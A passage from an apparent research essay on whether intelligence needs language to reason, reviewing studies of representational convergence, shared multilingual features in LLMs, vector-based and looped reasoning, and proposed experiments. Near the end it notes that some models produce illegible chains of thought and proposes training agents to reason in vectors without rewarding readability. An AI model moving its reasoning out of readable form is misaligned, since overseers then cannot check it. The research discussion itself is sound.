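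Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Keeping the number of neighbors at ten while the collection grows makes the test stricter, so at least some of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from the measurement. Shi and colleagues also show that the correction for size can remove a trend, so models might still be converging on a shared overall structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models converge on relations between items rather than on exact distances. It uses a network of the shortest links that connect all the items, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbor.

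So far, there is good evidence that models agree on broad categories, but much less that they agree on fine detail. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reasonably suggests that large datasets lead models to develop similar useful structures, which is a weaker claim than that models converge on reality itself. Even this agreement isn't fully independent, because people chose what to photograph as well as what to write. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build humanlike systems, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

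Even complete agreement between a vision model and a language model would lend little support to the argument that minds converge on inner speech. A vision model trained only on images contains no words, so whatever it shares with a language model can't be an English sentence.

### Concepts shared between languages

Something similar happens inside a single language model. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, much the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

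A model trained mostly on English might be translating everything into English first. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found some evidence of this. When models wrote in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, their activations for meaningful words first came close to English and only later to the language they were writing in. Vectors added to steer the models also worked better when they were computed from English text. Still, a state can be closer to English than to any other language without being in English, because it may be far from all of them.

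In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of languages to test whether models need English to form concepts shared across languages. In their 12-layer models, features in the middle layers tended to respond to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one. The same pattern appeared in a model trained equally on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. So shared concepts don't depend on English, though a model trained mostly on English may still lean towards it.

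*When Less Language is More* (2025) removes language-specific components from a model's activations and reports that this improves reasoning in several languages. This suggests that some of the reasoning inside the model's layers doesn't depend on which language it is using. But the language of the written steps can matter. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a model reason in a chosen language by starting its reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" into that language. The choice of language affected how varied the model's answers were, even though the questions and answers were in English.

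These findings support Wentworth's picture of a mind whose thoughts aren't mostly in words. They are weak evidence about convergence between minds, though, because a single network learned all the languages. Storing the idea of largeness once takes less space than storing it once per language, so training favors sharing it across languages. The network also learned its concepts from text, so even a feature that belongs to no particular language may be one that a network could learn only from language.

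### The same map, different ways of using it

Agreement between minds on representations would show that they arrange what they know in similar ways, but not that they get from one thought to the next in the same way. Two drivers can memorize the same map of a city, for example, while one plans a route by saying street names to herself and the other by picturing the turns. Comparing only their maps would not reveal this difference.

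In the experiment with Coconut, a method that feeds vectors back into a model instead of words, copies of the same GPT-2 were trained to reason in different media. Some learned to write out their steps, while others learned to reason in vectors. They all started with the same weights, and so with identical representations.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for a gap between representation and reasoning in 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems and scored how similarly the models processed them, from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's activations began to show whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. The models apparently processed the questions in similar ways at first and then diverged.

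Usama and Chang conclude that the models share ways of processing input but not strategies of reasoning. This is plausible, but the later layers also prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so some of the disagreement there may come from wording. Much of the early agreement may also come from the transformer design, since untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison.

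### Experiments that could separate the two positions

Better evidence would come from systems that don't get their words from people, or that could easily stop using words. In the table below, one position is that general intelligences normally need language to develop or to reason well, and the other is that language is one option among several.

| Test | Prediction if language is normally needed | Prediction if language is one option | Results so far |
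|---|---|---|---|
| Train systems on nonlinguistic data alone | They match animals but struggle with other minds, analogies and a wide range of new skills | With enough varied experience, they acquire these abilities too | Small systems solve some hard puzzles, but none is general |
| Compare loops with written steps at equal compute | Written steps stay ahead as models and budgets grow | Loops catch up or overtake them | Loops help a little; nobody has run the full comparison |
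| Use reinforcement learning without human text | Agents become general only if they develop something like words | Agents become general without it | Agents master board games without words, but not a wide range of tasks |
| Let agents choose their medium | They keep human language or a close substitute | They alter or abandon it without losing ability | Some text becomes hard to read, but agents have had little real choice |

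Lupyan and colleagues propose the first test and predict the struggles listed in the table. For the kinds of intelligence that animals have, they expect nonlinguistic data to be enough, and often better than language. For the test to be fair, researchers would have to give both groups nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. If the systems without language failed, this would show that they needed to learn from language, but not that they needed to reason in it. Researchers could add a third group that learns from text but cannot write out its steps.

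The closest results come from small networks that learn to solve puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) trained a network with two layers and 7 million parameters on puzzles without text. The network repeatedly revises its internal state before giving an answer. It solved 45% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, and 8% in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. These scores beat those of most language models at the time, including DeepSeek R1, but GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on ARC-AGI-2 without writing out its reasoning.

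These systems show that a network can solve some abstract puzzles without learning a language. They are far from general, because each one learns from solved examples of the kind of puzzle it will face. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that the high scores also rely on training with many altered copies of the puzzles and combining several attempts at each answer. In newer tests, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a best score of 98% on Sudoku but only 11% on ARC-AGI-2 with one attempt. Nobody has tested whether such a network can work out what another person believes. These systems are therefore compatible with Lupyan and colleagues' prediction but hardly test it.

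For the second test, researchers would train one model to reason by looping and another to reason by writing, using the same compute for training and for each problem. Existing comparisons mostly compare looped models with ordinary ones. The Coconut experiment compared vectors with written steps, but only in GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. If the writing model did better, this might only be because models have seen so much text, so the experiment would also need a model that writes in an artificial code it has practiced just as much.

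In the third test, an agent would learn entirely by trial and error in a rich environment, so it couldn't have copied its words from people. Researchers would check whether the agent developed reusable symbols and a grammar, and used them when no other agent was listening. Agents that have to cooperate will probably invent signals of some kind, but these would be evidence about communication and not necessarily about thought.

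DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is a partial result. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs of the time. It plans without words, by searching through possible moves and estimating numerically how good each position is. But board games have simple rules and a clear winner, and can be played millions of times. In an open-ended world, an agent that starts with no knowledge may almost never succeed at anything difficult, so it would get very little reward to learn from. If such an agent failed, the cause could be slow learning rather than the lack of a language.

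The last test is the easiest to run on today's models, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Some models produce illegible chains of thought, which is a partial result, but those models could only write tokens. Yu and colleagues survey systems in which agents exchange vectors instead of text, but engineers chose that medium for them. A fairer experiment would let agents use both text and vectors, train them long enough to become skilled at either, and not reward them for being readable.

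If the agents kept using English, this would be weak evidence that English is the best medium, because they start out much better at it. Both positions predict they would keep it for a while. If they abandoned it and did at least as well on a wide range of new tasks, that would be much stronger evidence that a general intelligence can reason without it. They would still have learned from human text, so the result wouldn't show that they could have become intelligent without language.
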